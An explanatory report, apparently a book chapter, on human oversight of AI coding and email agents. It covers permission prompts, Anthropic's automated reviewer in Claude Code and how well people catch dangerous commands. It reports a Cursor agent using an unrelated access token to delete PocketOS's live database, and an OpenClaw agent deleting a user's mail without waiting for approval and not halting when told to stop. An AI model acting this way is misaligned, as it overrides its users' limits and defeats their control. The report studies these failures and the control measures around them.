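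*Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) lets a person or another model pause, redirect or end the reasoning at linking words, and trains the reasoning model to work with this feedback. It reports shorter reasoning with no loss of accuracy. Linking words give a supervisor regular opportunities to comment, but they can easily come halfway through an analysis.

Yakushev and colleagues prompt the model with a yes-or-no question about whether the thoughts so far are enough to write the next part of the response. Their software does this at the end of each paragraph, or after 20 tokens if that comes first. If "no" is the likelier answer, the response pauses while the thinking continues. When they instead asked whether the model should pause, it paused more often, which suggests a bias towards "yes". Small models often began their answers too soon. The model's answer is therefore useful for reducing delays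 but is not a dependable sign that the analysis is complete.

Checking the answer works better, at least on some questions. *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes a controller that reads intermediate answers and cancels the reasoning once it accepts one. Across 768 questions, this cut the average time from 7.5 to 5.0 seconds, while correct answers fell from 654 to 652. The controller stopped 369 runs early. The accepted answer was wrong in 25 of them, but further reasoning would have corrected only two. In most of those runs, the analysis was effectively finished when the controller stopped it. Software can find that endpoint by testing the answer, even if nothing in the wording marks it. An agent choosing its next command rarely has such a compact answer to test.

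A supervisor could also instruct the model to announce when its analysis is done and then wait, but on current evidence that would be unreliable. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *ReasonIF* that reasoning models often fail to follow instructions about the reasoning itself. Extra training raised GPT-OSS-20B's score for following such instructions only from 0.11 to 0.27.

An interruption, like thought editing, comes too early to be an intervention point, even when it is well timed. It can still prevent a good deal of wasted work by giving the model a missing fact early, provided the model doesn't misapply or drop it.

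## Approving each tool call: permission prompts in Claude Code

A finished tool call is the first thing in an agent's run that a person can accept or refuse, because it is fully written out and the harness can wait before running it. Coding agents ask for permission at this point. Anthropic has published detailed figures on how people answer these prompts in Claude Code, and it cited them in August 2026 when it handed most of the prompts to a second model.

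### What the prompt shows

*Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. If a user asks it to fix a failing test, it can read the project's files without asking. Before it changes a file, a prompt shows the lines it would remove and add, and before it runs a script, a prompt shows the command. The user can approve, refuse, or approve and tell Claude Code not to ask again about similar commands.

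This kind of prompt is level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation, but choosing "don't ask again" moves every matching command to level 7 or higher. People make this large change with one click, while they are trying to get on with something else.

A prompt for an edit shows the user more than a prompt for a command, because it contains the whole edit, while a command can run other code that the prompt doesn't show. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes "make clean && make", which follows instructions in a project file called the Makefile. The user sees the same command in the same prompt whether those instructions delete only the build folder, as in one project, or the source code and its entire history, as in another.

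This problem also occurs in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of file damage by agents, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. One command was "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

A tool call is written out in full, but the text may not show everything the call will do. A permission prompt meets the first three conditions for an intervention point by design. The evidence on approvals mostly concerns the fourth, whether the person has enough time and information to judge the call.

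### What Anthropic measured

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many people click through by reflex. It may well be right, but the rate itself is poor evidence. Let d be the share of prompts that ask for something dangerous, c the share of those that the user refuses, and f the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses. Then

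approval rate = 1 − cd − f(1 − d)

If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, the approval rates of a user who catches every dangerous one and a user who catches none differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. The approval rate therefore provides almost no information about c, the share of dangerous calls that users catch, which is what matters for safety. Users also reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of single calls. This could be because they read plans more closely or because a plan contains more to disagree with.

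Anthropic also measured c, which requires showing people something dangerous. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, which ran in a test environment, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated reviewer.

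The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that the reviewer had allowed. The rest of the table follows from these numbers.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

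The right-hand column shows that the testers rarely caught what the software missed. They stopped about 5% of the 116 commands that got past the software reviewer, a lower rate than for the commands it had caught.

Testers also seemed to pay less attention as a session went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains part of the drop, but the late group may also have contained more careless testers, because people who answer prompts without reading them get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random or compared the same people early and late.

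The larger doubt is that the testers had little to lose. They weren't working on their own projects, and a command that would destroy a company's database destroys nothing of value in a test environment. Some may have noticed the command and reasonably not cared. A developer with years of work on the machine would probably look harder, but may also have approved thousands of harmless prompts over the previous months. It isn't clear which effect is larger. The study also doesn't report false alarm rates for either side, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

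Anthropic's third comparison uses sessions of real work. In May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade each one for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant something like deleting rows from a business's live database. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

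These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't show how often each mode produces a harmful session. If there were equal numbers of manual and automated sessions, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 2,600 of the automated ones, the percentages would correspond to 63 and 62 harmful sessions, almost the same number. Users also chose their own mode, and people who work on production systems may be more likely to keep manual approval. The comparison is consistent with the automated reviewer being safer, but it can't establish that.

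Anthropic was evaluating its own product and had commercial reasons to want fewer interruptions. In the same announcement, it says that auto mode makes its models more practical for long tasks and that teams using it produce about 25% more proposed code changes. Still, the tester study is large, and its main result is so lopsided that a moderate bias wouldn't reverse it. But the finding that people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands comes from paid testers in one setting, and other studies give quite different figures.

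Anthropic's data on settings are harder to dispute because they only record what users did. By June 2026, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found the same habit in reports of damage, with 80 of 290 involving automatic approval. Without an automated reviewer, then, many users' tool calls would realistically have gone unreviewed.

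### Independent studies of step-by-step approval

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied mistakes that a prompt for a single call can hide. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is allowed, the recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, but the call would send the auditor the raw rows, which the user had ruled out.

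Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each received one of four versions of the prompt and 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Some unsafe requests were recognisable from the call alone, and others only from earlier steps.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
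| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped a good deal. The last step, rearranging the facts so that one sentence states the action's result, may have helped further, but the difference after adjustment was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. An interval about this wide is to be expected with 20 people per version. The two fullest versions did equally badly on violations that depended on a chain of several steps, with seven of 30 approved in each.

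A developer who spent 33 seconds on each of 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them. Even with the best prompt, almost a quarter of the unsafe requests got through.

A second study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), involved people who don't write software. The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan preregistered the study, fixing the main analyses before collecting the data.

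The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked the seven unrequested actions 59.6% of the time, while 94.1% of the necessary actions went ahead. Approval of the unrequested actions varied widely. Thirty participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind, but only seven approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Without the airport call, the blocking rate rises to about 68%. So some of these approvals weren't failures of attention, because people can be happy with an action they didn't request.

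For another 44 participants, a model sorted the actions first. It let eight necessary ones run without a prompt and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% for those who saw all 18 prompts. The result doesn't support the idea that cutting the number of prompts is enough to make people more careful. It doesn't refute the fatigue explanation either, because 18 prompts are perhaps too few to tire anyone.

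The remaining 35 wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private data. For each, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves as actions came up. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. This group blocked the least overall, yet all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

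The three main studies can be set side by side, though they differ in nearly everything.

| Study | People | Bad actions among those reviewed | Bad actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more prompts | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
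| Yan, every action approved by hand | 34 non-programmers | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The most plausible reason for the gap is that bad requests came up more often in the other two studies than in Anthropic's. A person who meets one every second or third prompt soon learns to look for them, while participants in Anthropic's study had nothing to learn from until it was too late. Bad requests are also rare in real work, but there, as in the other two studies, people know what they asked for and have some reason to care. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare, and recommend varying the proportion of violations in future studies. Until somebody does that with developers working on their own code, the true figure for Claude Code users could be well above 13.6%, but there is no good evidence that it is high.

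Smaller studies suggest that people often have trouble noticing when a moment calls for their judgement. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Strategies built around a plan made the agent's problematic actions less frequent, but did much less to help people correct a problem once it was visible. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missing actions because the screen changed too fast. Many protected themselves by ending the task whenever the agent did something unexpected, which worked even when they hadn't identified what was wrong.

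The interface tested in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find errors in an agent's record faster, but Hossain and colleagues note that it also raised their false confidence. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported that how closely they monitor an agent varies with the apparent risk, their trust in the agent, the time available and how tired they are. A permission system that assumes constant attention doesn't match how these practitioners say they work.

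### A second model takes over the prompt

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code still required users to approve every file write and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In auto mode, a second model, the reviewer, decides whether to approve actions in the user's place. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and current versions use it by default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Users can switch back at any time, and any default they had already chosen stays unless they agree to change it.

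Claude Code first applies any rules that the user has written. It then lets through most actions that only read and most edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later with version control. The reviewer sees only the remaining calls, mainly shell commands and network operations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a review in two stages. The reviewer first gives a one-token answer, with instructions to lean towards blocking. It writes out its reasoning and decides again only if that answer is "block".

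The reviewer sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. It doesn't see the agent's thoughts, the agent's messages to the user, or the tool results. Anthropic wants it to judge the agent's actions rather than the agent's description of them. In tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. The reviewer missed the fewest of these when it saw only the tool calls, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

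The reviewer compares what the user asked for with what the agent is about to do, and ignores everything in between. It doesn't need to find where the agent's analysis ended and its decision began, and uncertainty about whether thoughts cause actions, or when a model settles on a call, doesn't affect the comparison. Anthropic has in effect placed its check between the decision and implementation stages of automation, on the assumption that the check can work without reading the agent's reasoning.

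One drawback of this design is that if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few such missing facts. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether there is any and passes the result to the reviewer. The reviewer also doesn't always check each call separately, because when a setting called Code Mode is on, it reads each script once but not the individual calls inside it.

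How well the reviewer works depends enormously on the test.

| Test | Bad actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commands from the tester study | 11% | Not reported |
| Anthropic, 52 real cases of Claude exceeding its instructions | 17% | – |
| Anthropic, 10,000 tool calls by its employees | – | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous tasks, all changes | 81.0% | – |
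| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous tasks, only the changes reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The last two rows come from an independent test in April 2026. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose target, scope or risk was not. More than a third of the resulting changes were edits to project files, which the reviewer never sees. The researchers stress that their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were so different. Anthropic has since revised the reviewer, so the numbers may have improved.

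Still, the pattern helps interpret the tester study. A model should do best on "clearly dangerous" commands, since judging them takes little knowledge of what the user meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Because the user knows what "clean up" meant while the reviewer has to guess, people may compare much better on ambiguous requests than they did in Anthropic's study. Nobody seems to have tested people and the reviewer on the same ambiguous cases, which would be more informative than repeating the study with obvious ones.

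Wu, Chen and colleagues also tested auto mode on 682 tasks where a careless agent would cause harm, though with an OpenAI model standing in for Anthropic's reviewer. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% for the same agent without any approval. Their own system reduced it to 6.7% by first running each command in an isolated copy of the project and showing a reviewer which files had changed. If the reviewer refused, the system discarded the changes. This deals with the Makefile problem, because the reviewer learns what the command did instead of inferring it from the text. It also moves the boundary slightly, since the command runs before the review but its effects don't count until the reviewer accepts them. This works for files on one machine but not for an email or a payment, because discarding the copy can't undo them.

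### When the person comes back in

When the reviewer allows a call, it runs and appears in the session record. For the user, this is about level 7 on the old scale, or higher if they aren't watching. When the reviewer blocks a call, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for another way to do the task. The user gets a notification and can approve the blocked action from a list.

Prompts return when the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Approving the next prompted action switches auto mode back on. Some actions always go to the user, including any that match an "ask" rule the user has written. Claude Code also asks before the first time it reads a file outside the project with its file tools. Users can also state limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks attempts to send code to the shared repository until the user lifts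 the restriction. The reviewer finds that message by rereading the conversation, and the message can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written "deny" rule for any limit that must hold.

Apart from those fixed exceptions, Claude Code involves the user again only after the reviewer has objected to something. A dangerous call that the reviewer misses produces no prompt or notification. Judging by the tester study, asking the user about these calls would add little, since people caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer missed. It would help more when the user knows something the reviewer can't, such as which of two similarly named servers customers are using.

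Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and states in its documentation that auto mode does not replace review of sensitive operations. It also concedes that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. There is some tension in relying on human review in the most dangerous cases when that kind of review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice makes more sense if reviews are rare and the person doing them knows the system. An "ask" rule allows roughly that by keeping a prompt for one type of command, such as a push to the shared repository, while auto mode handles the rest.

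## A production database deleted in nine seconds

A permission prompt protects only against calls that the harness shows to someone before running them. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, apparently without anyone approving the command. PocketOS is a small company that provides car-rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on servers run by Railway, a cloud hosting company.

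Most of what is known comes from two interested parties. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gave the founder's account during the outage and blamed Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gave Railway's side a few days later. The two accounts agree on the command that caused the deletion but differ on some of the circumstances.

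### The date and the recovery

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane posted his account on Saturday the 25th, wrote that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and placed it one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page also gives the 24th. Other dates probably come from the publicity. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* for ABC News, calls Sunday the day after the incident, but it was the day after Crane's post. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is dated 27 April, by which time the data was back.

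At first, the newest backup that PocketOS could find was three months old. Crane spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that the recovery took 30 minutes after his team connected with Crane, but by then the outage had lasted more than 30 hours.

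Crane had written that the deletion also removed the backups because Railway stored them in the same volume (a unit of disk storage) as the database. Abdelwahab writes instead that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's interface, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The popular claim that the agent destroyed every copy of the company's data is therefore wrong.

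### From a credential error to a deletion

The agent was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them. It eventually used an access token, a secret string that works like a password for software and is unrelated to the tokens a language model writes.

| Event | Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent meets a credential mismatch in staging | Acquisition | Crane's account |
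| It settles on deleting a storage volume as the fix | Analysis and decision | Inferred from what it did |
| It finds an access token in a file unrelated to the task | Acquisition | Crane's account; Railway confirms that the token was on the user's machine |
| It issues a command to delete one volume | Decision complete | Crane and Railway both print the command |
| Railway accepts the access token and deletes the volume | Implementation | Railway confirms it |

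The order of the second and third rows is uncertain. Crane writes that the agent chose to delete the volume and then looked for a way to do it, but his post doesn't include the thoughts and tool calls that led up to the command. An agent with a credential problem has an ordinary reason to look for credentials, so it could plausibly have found the access token while troubleshooting and only then decided on the deletion that the token made possible. In that case, the search was harmless when it began rather than already part of a destructive plan.

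The nine seconds cover only the deletion. The agent spent an unknown amount of time reading files beforehand, so someone following the session might have had minutes to react.

### The explanation written afterwards

Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and it replied with what he calls a confession. It wrote that it had guessed a deletion in staging would affect only staging, hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had broken every principle it had been given. Many news stories quoted the reply as an account of the agent's reasoning.

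The agent's reply is better read as new text, which the model wrote with the outcome and an accusing question in its context. Anyone who knew that a deletion meant for staging had hit the live database could have written "I guessed" without having seen it happen. Models can also give fluent reasons for choices that had other causes, as the steering experiments on tool calls showed. Commenters on the forum Hacker News made much the same objection within hours of reading the post, though one added that such explanations match independent analysis more often than chance. That seems fair, and it makes the reply a reasonable source of hypotheses about what went wrong.

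Crane confirms the agent's statement that nobody had asked for a deletion, and he confirms that the rules it cites are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own project's. But the rule the agent quotes at most length forbids destructive git commands, which act on the history of a code project, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. The agent treats the rule as covering anything destructive, which is a sensible reading of its purpose, but Crane's claim that the agent listed the safety rules and admitted violating each one is stronger than the reply supports.

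The statement about a shared volume can't be checked in the same way, and whether it is true affects which safeguards would have worked. Railway describes the volume only as a production volume, meaning that it belonged to the live system.

### What a person could have stopped

Someone reading along could have seen the agent open a file that had nothing to do with its task. That would have been a weak signal, for the reason already given, and few supervisors would stop an agent for reading a file. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, an option added on 1 October 2026 makes the agent ask before it reads anything outside the project folder. The default still allows such reads, and the option wouldn't help if the access token was in a file inside the project, which Crane's description doesn't rule out.

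The public record doesn't show whether the agent wrote out its decision to delete before issuing the command. If it did, a reader would have had good reason to interrupt, because deleting storage is an odd way to fix a login problem.

The command was a much better opportunity to stop the deletion. It was a single web request containing the word "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID, and a person who had asked for routine work in staging could have refused it without knowing anything else. But the command didn't show that the volume held live customer data, so a tired developer who believed it was a staging volume might have let it through.

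Neither Crane nor Railway mentions the setting that determines whether Cursor showed anyone the command. Cursor's *Terminal* documentation, from about two weeks after the incident, lists three modes.

| Mode | What should have happened to the command |
|---|---|
| Ask Every Time | Cursor waits for the user's approval |
| Run in Sandbox, with default network settings | The command fails to reach Railway, and the user can skip it or run it without the sandbox |
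| Run Everything | The command runs at once |

Cursor's sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, blocked network access by default, and Railway wasn't among the sites it allowed when a user turned access on. But commands on a user's trusted list skipped the sandbox, so it wouldn't have blocked this request if the developer had once trusted "curl", the program that sent it. A bug report from before the incident, *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, also describes Cursor's network blocking on Windows as only "best-effort". The protection PocketOS had may therefore have differed from what Cursor documented.

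In a later post, quoted on Hacker News, Crane wrote that the agent "wasn't autonomous" and had been in plan mode, which he says Cursor markets as read-only until the user approves. If he is right, a safeguard was on and failed. He cites a Cursor employee who admitted in December 2025 that there was a critical bug in how plan mode enforced its limits. Some commenters didn't believe Crane. Cursor could presumably resolve the question from its records, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

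Cursor has since changed its settings, but did not present the changes as a response to PocketOS. On 22 May it withdrew the Ask Every Time setting for new users, though they can still get the same effect with an empty list of trusted commands. A week later it made automated review the recommended default. With this setting, a command like this one would normally fail in the sandbox, and a second model would then review any attempt to rerun it outside the sandbox. Cursor warns that the second model can allow calls the user would have blocked.

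### Railway had a delay, but not on this path

Railway's software could still have delayed the deletion after the command left Crane's machine. Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their servers, gave them 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. But the agent used the API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands, where the same deletion took effect immediately. Abdelwahab explains that the API had always run whatever operation an authenticated program called. In effect, Railway treated a valid access token as proof that somebody had already made the decision properly.

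That assumption had failed eleven days earlier for a customer who mentioned no agent. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) described trying to fix a conflict between two volumes with the same API call and deleting the one that held live data. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard and that the API bypassed it. So Railway knew about the gap before the PocketOS incident, because a customer had made a similar mistake.

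Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, for instance by text message or email. Several commenters on Hacker News pointed out that if an API replied "are you sure?", the same agent would probably answer "yes", and if it required two calls, the agent would make both. A confirmation adds a person to the process only if it reaches them by a route that the agent doesn't control. Another commenter objected that requiring a human for every deletion would defeat the purpose of an API, since companies use it to create and remove test systems automatically all day. This is a good argument against confirming every deletion, but a much weaker one against confirming the deletion of a live database, which a company should rarely need to do. Amazon's cloud service offers a protection flag that must be removed with a separate request before the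 deletion can go ahead, but an agent with full permissions could remove the flag too.

Railway now waits 48 hours before making API deletions permanent, as it already did for dashboard deletions, and the delay also covers backups. This resembles the time-limited veto at level 6 of the old scale of automation. Unlike a confirmation, the delay lets a person judge the action after seeing its consequences. PocketOS's product stopped working, so nobody there had to work out from an ID which volume would be deleted. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so 48 hours would have been ample. The drawbacks are that the service still goes down until someone restores the volume, and that a deletion becomes permanent if nobody notices it within two days.

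### A narrower access token

Permissions in the receiving system, by contrast, can block an action without anyone having to be present. PocketOS had created the access token to add and remove web domains. If Railway had accepted the token only for that purpose, the agent's command would have returned an error, regardless of what the agent had concluded or which mode Cursor was in.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether this was possible. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers and that he got no warning. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process made it unclear which to choose and that the easiest route gave the widest access. Both can be largely right, because the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, while Crane needed a limit on what it could do. If the domains belonged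 to the live system, as customers' web addresses usually would, a token confined to the live system might still have been able to delete that system's database. A token confined to staging would have been safer, unless the two environments actually shared the volume.

Railway also recommends connecting agents through its own server for AI tools, which offers a fixed set of operations and leaves no long-lived tokens on disk. Abdelwahab writes that an agent therefore can't "go rogue" there, but that is true only if the agent has no other access to Railway. The PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's existing protections by finding an old access token and calling the API directly, and an agent using the new server could do the same if it found such a token. PocketOS could have prevented this by keeping the token where the agent couldn't read it. Many commenters on Hacker News mainly blamed the exposed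 token and the lack of a recent backup with another company.

### Whether there was a gap

One could read the incident as a case of merged stages. The model received an error message and issued a deletion, and no one outside the model can say where diagnosis turned into choice. This reading is hard to dispute for the part of the run inside the model. It also describes the experience of the people at PocketOS, who learned of the decision from its result.

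But the deletion had to pass through Cursor and then Railway before it took effect, and each could have held it for as long as its settings required. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April lost live data at the same unguarded step in Railway. Railway then added a guard there by changing its own software, without changing the model or Cursor's loop. The evidence therefore favours the reading that gaps between stages existed and that permissions and settings left them unguarded. If Crane is right about plan mode, though, one of the gaps had a guard that didn't work.

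All of these guards had to be in place before the agent started. A person can stop an agent partway through deleting emails one by one, but here a single request did all the damage before anyone could intervene. Crane told Leib that he had thought he was protected, and that he still uses AI every day.

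## Stopping an agent that is already running

Unlike the PocketOS agent, many agents do damage over a long series of tool calls, so someone who lets them run can still step in when something looks wrong. This kind of supervision, roughly level 7 on the old scale of automation, requires a way to stop the agent, and in one well-known case the obvious way didn't work.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions through a chat app. After it had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, she gave it access to her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

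Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, reproduces Yue's posts of 23 February and describes the screenshot she attached. It shows the agent running commands that move mail to the trash. One command, labelled the "nuclear option" in a comment, covers everything older than 15 February that isn't on a keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asks what is going on. She writes "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent keeps running commands. She eventually ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

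Accounts differ on how much mail the agent deleted. Goldman wrote in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) that it deleted the entire inbox. The researcher Kate Crawford said the same at a technology conference, according to Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026). TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) gives the figure as more than 200 emails, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) gives it as "hundreds". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete mail. The posts that Willison reproduces give no number. The agent probably didn't delete the entire inbox, because the command in the screenshot spared recent mail and the keep list, and Yue cut the run short. Gmail normally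 keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she could probably have restored most of them.

### An instruction that existed only as text

Yue had asked the agent to analyse the inbox, propose a decision, and wait for her agreement before implementing it, which is level 5 on the old scale. But she set this stage boundary in the conversation, and the harness evidently ran the deletion commands without asking her. The release notes of OpenClaw (2026) from that week list fixes to a feature that holds shell commands for approval, so OpenClaw already had that feature.

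Yue says the instruction was lost during compaction. When search results from a large inbox fill the model's context, the software compacts it by summarising the older part of the conversation, then continues from the summary. In this case, the summary seems to have kept the task of clearing out old mail but dropped the instruction to wait.

Yue's explanation fits the evidence, though outsiders have only her posts and the screenshot. The reference to a keep list suggests that some results of the earlier review were still available to the model. Afterwards the agent wrote that Yue had a right to be upset and that it would make her instruction a permanent rule. That message, like the PocketOS agent's confession, is poor evidence of what happened.

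The test inbox probably didn't reveal the problem because it was too small to fill the context. Yue called this a "rookie mistake", but it is easy to make, since weeks of good results usually justify more trust. Compaction is most likely in long episodes, and it starts with the oldest text, where people tend to state limits on the agent.

OpenClaw can keep standing instructions in a file called MEMORY.md, whose contents survive compaction. If Yue's instruction had been in that file, the model would probably still have had it, but stopping the agent would still have depended on the model following it. An approval setting in the harness works even if the model has lost the instruction or disregards it.

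### Messages and halts

A person who types "stop" may be sending the model a message or ordering the harness to halt. A message is added to the context, and the model responds to it, well or badly, in its next output. A halt order makes the harness end the loop without input from the model. OpenClaw accepts both in the same chat window and tells them apart by checking each message against a list of phrases.

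Before OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the harness halted only if the entire message was "/stop" or one of six words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt). The change added more than a dozen phrases. Openclaw Newsletter listed the release on 25 February, two days after Yue's posts. The code change doesn't mention her, but the new phrases match her messages so closely that her posts very probably prompted it.

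| Message | Halted the agent before the release | Halts it after the release |
|---|---|---|
| Yue's question at 6:00 | No | No |
| "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |
| "Stop" (which Yue didn't send on its own) | Yes | Yes |

The longer list would have helped Yue, but a stop phrase still works only when it is the whole message. If someone types "stop deleting my email", the text goes to the model as an ordinary message. The current list, in OpenClaw's *FAQ*, also omits "wait", which used to work.

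It is unclear when the model received Yue's messages, or whether it received them at all before she killed the processes. OpenClaw now delivers messages between tool calls by default, but under other settings, including an earlier default, they wait until the whole run has ended. The model may not yet have received the messages that news reports say the agent ignored. One comment in the screenshot reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If that loop was inside a single command, the model would have received "STOP OPENCLAW" only after the command had finished with the old mail, so it could not have obeyed any sooner.

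GitHub's command-line agent uses different keys for the two kinds of interruption. *Cancel and roll back* describes Ctrl+C as a hard stop and Esc as a more gradual intervention. Pressing Esc can refuse one permission request or clear queued messages while the current work continues. Keys are less ambiguous than phrases, but a user who presses Esc in a panic may only clear their queued messages while the agent keeps working.

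Halting the run may not stop a command that the agent has started in the background. OpenClaw's *FAQ* advises users to ask the agent to kill such a process, which means relying on the model again. Killing everything on the host computer, as Yue did, avoids this but requires access to that computer. Someone who was travelling would have needed another method, such as revoking the agent's access to the mailbox.

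### Changing the task partway through

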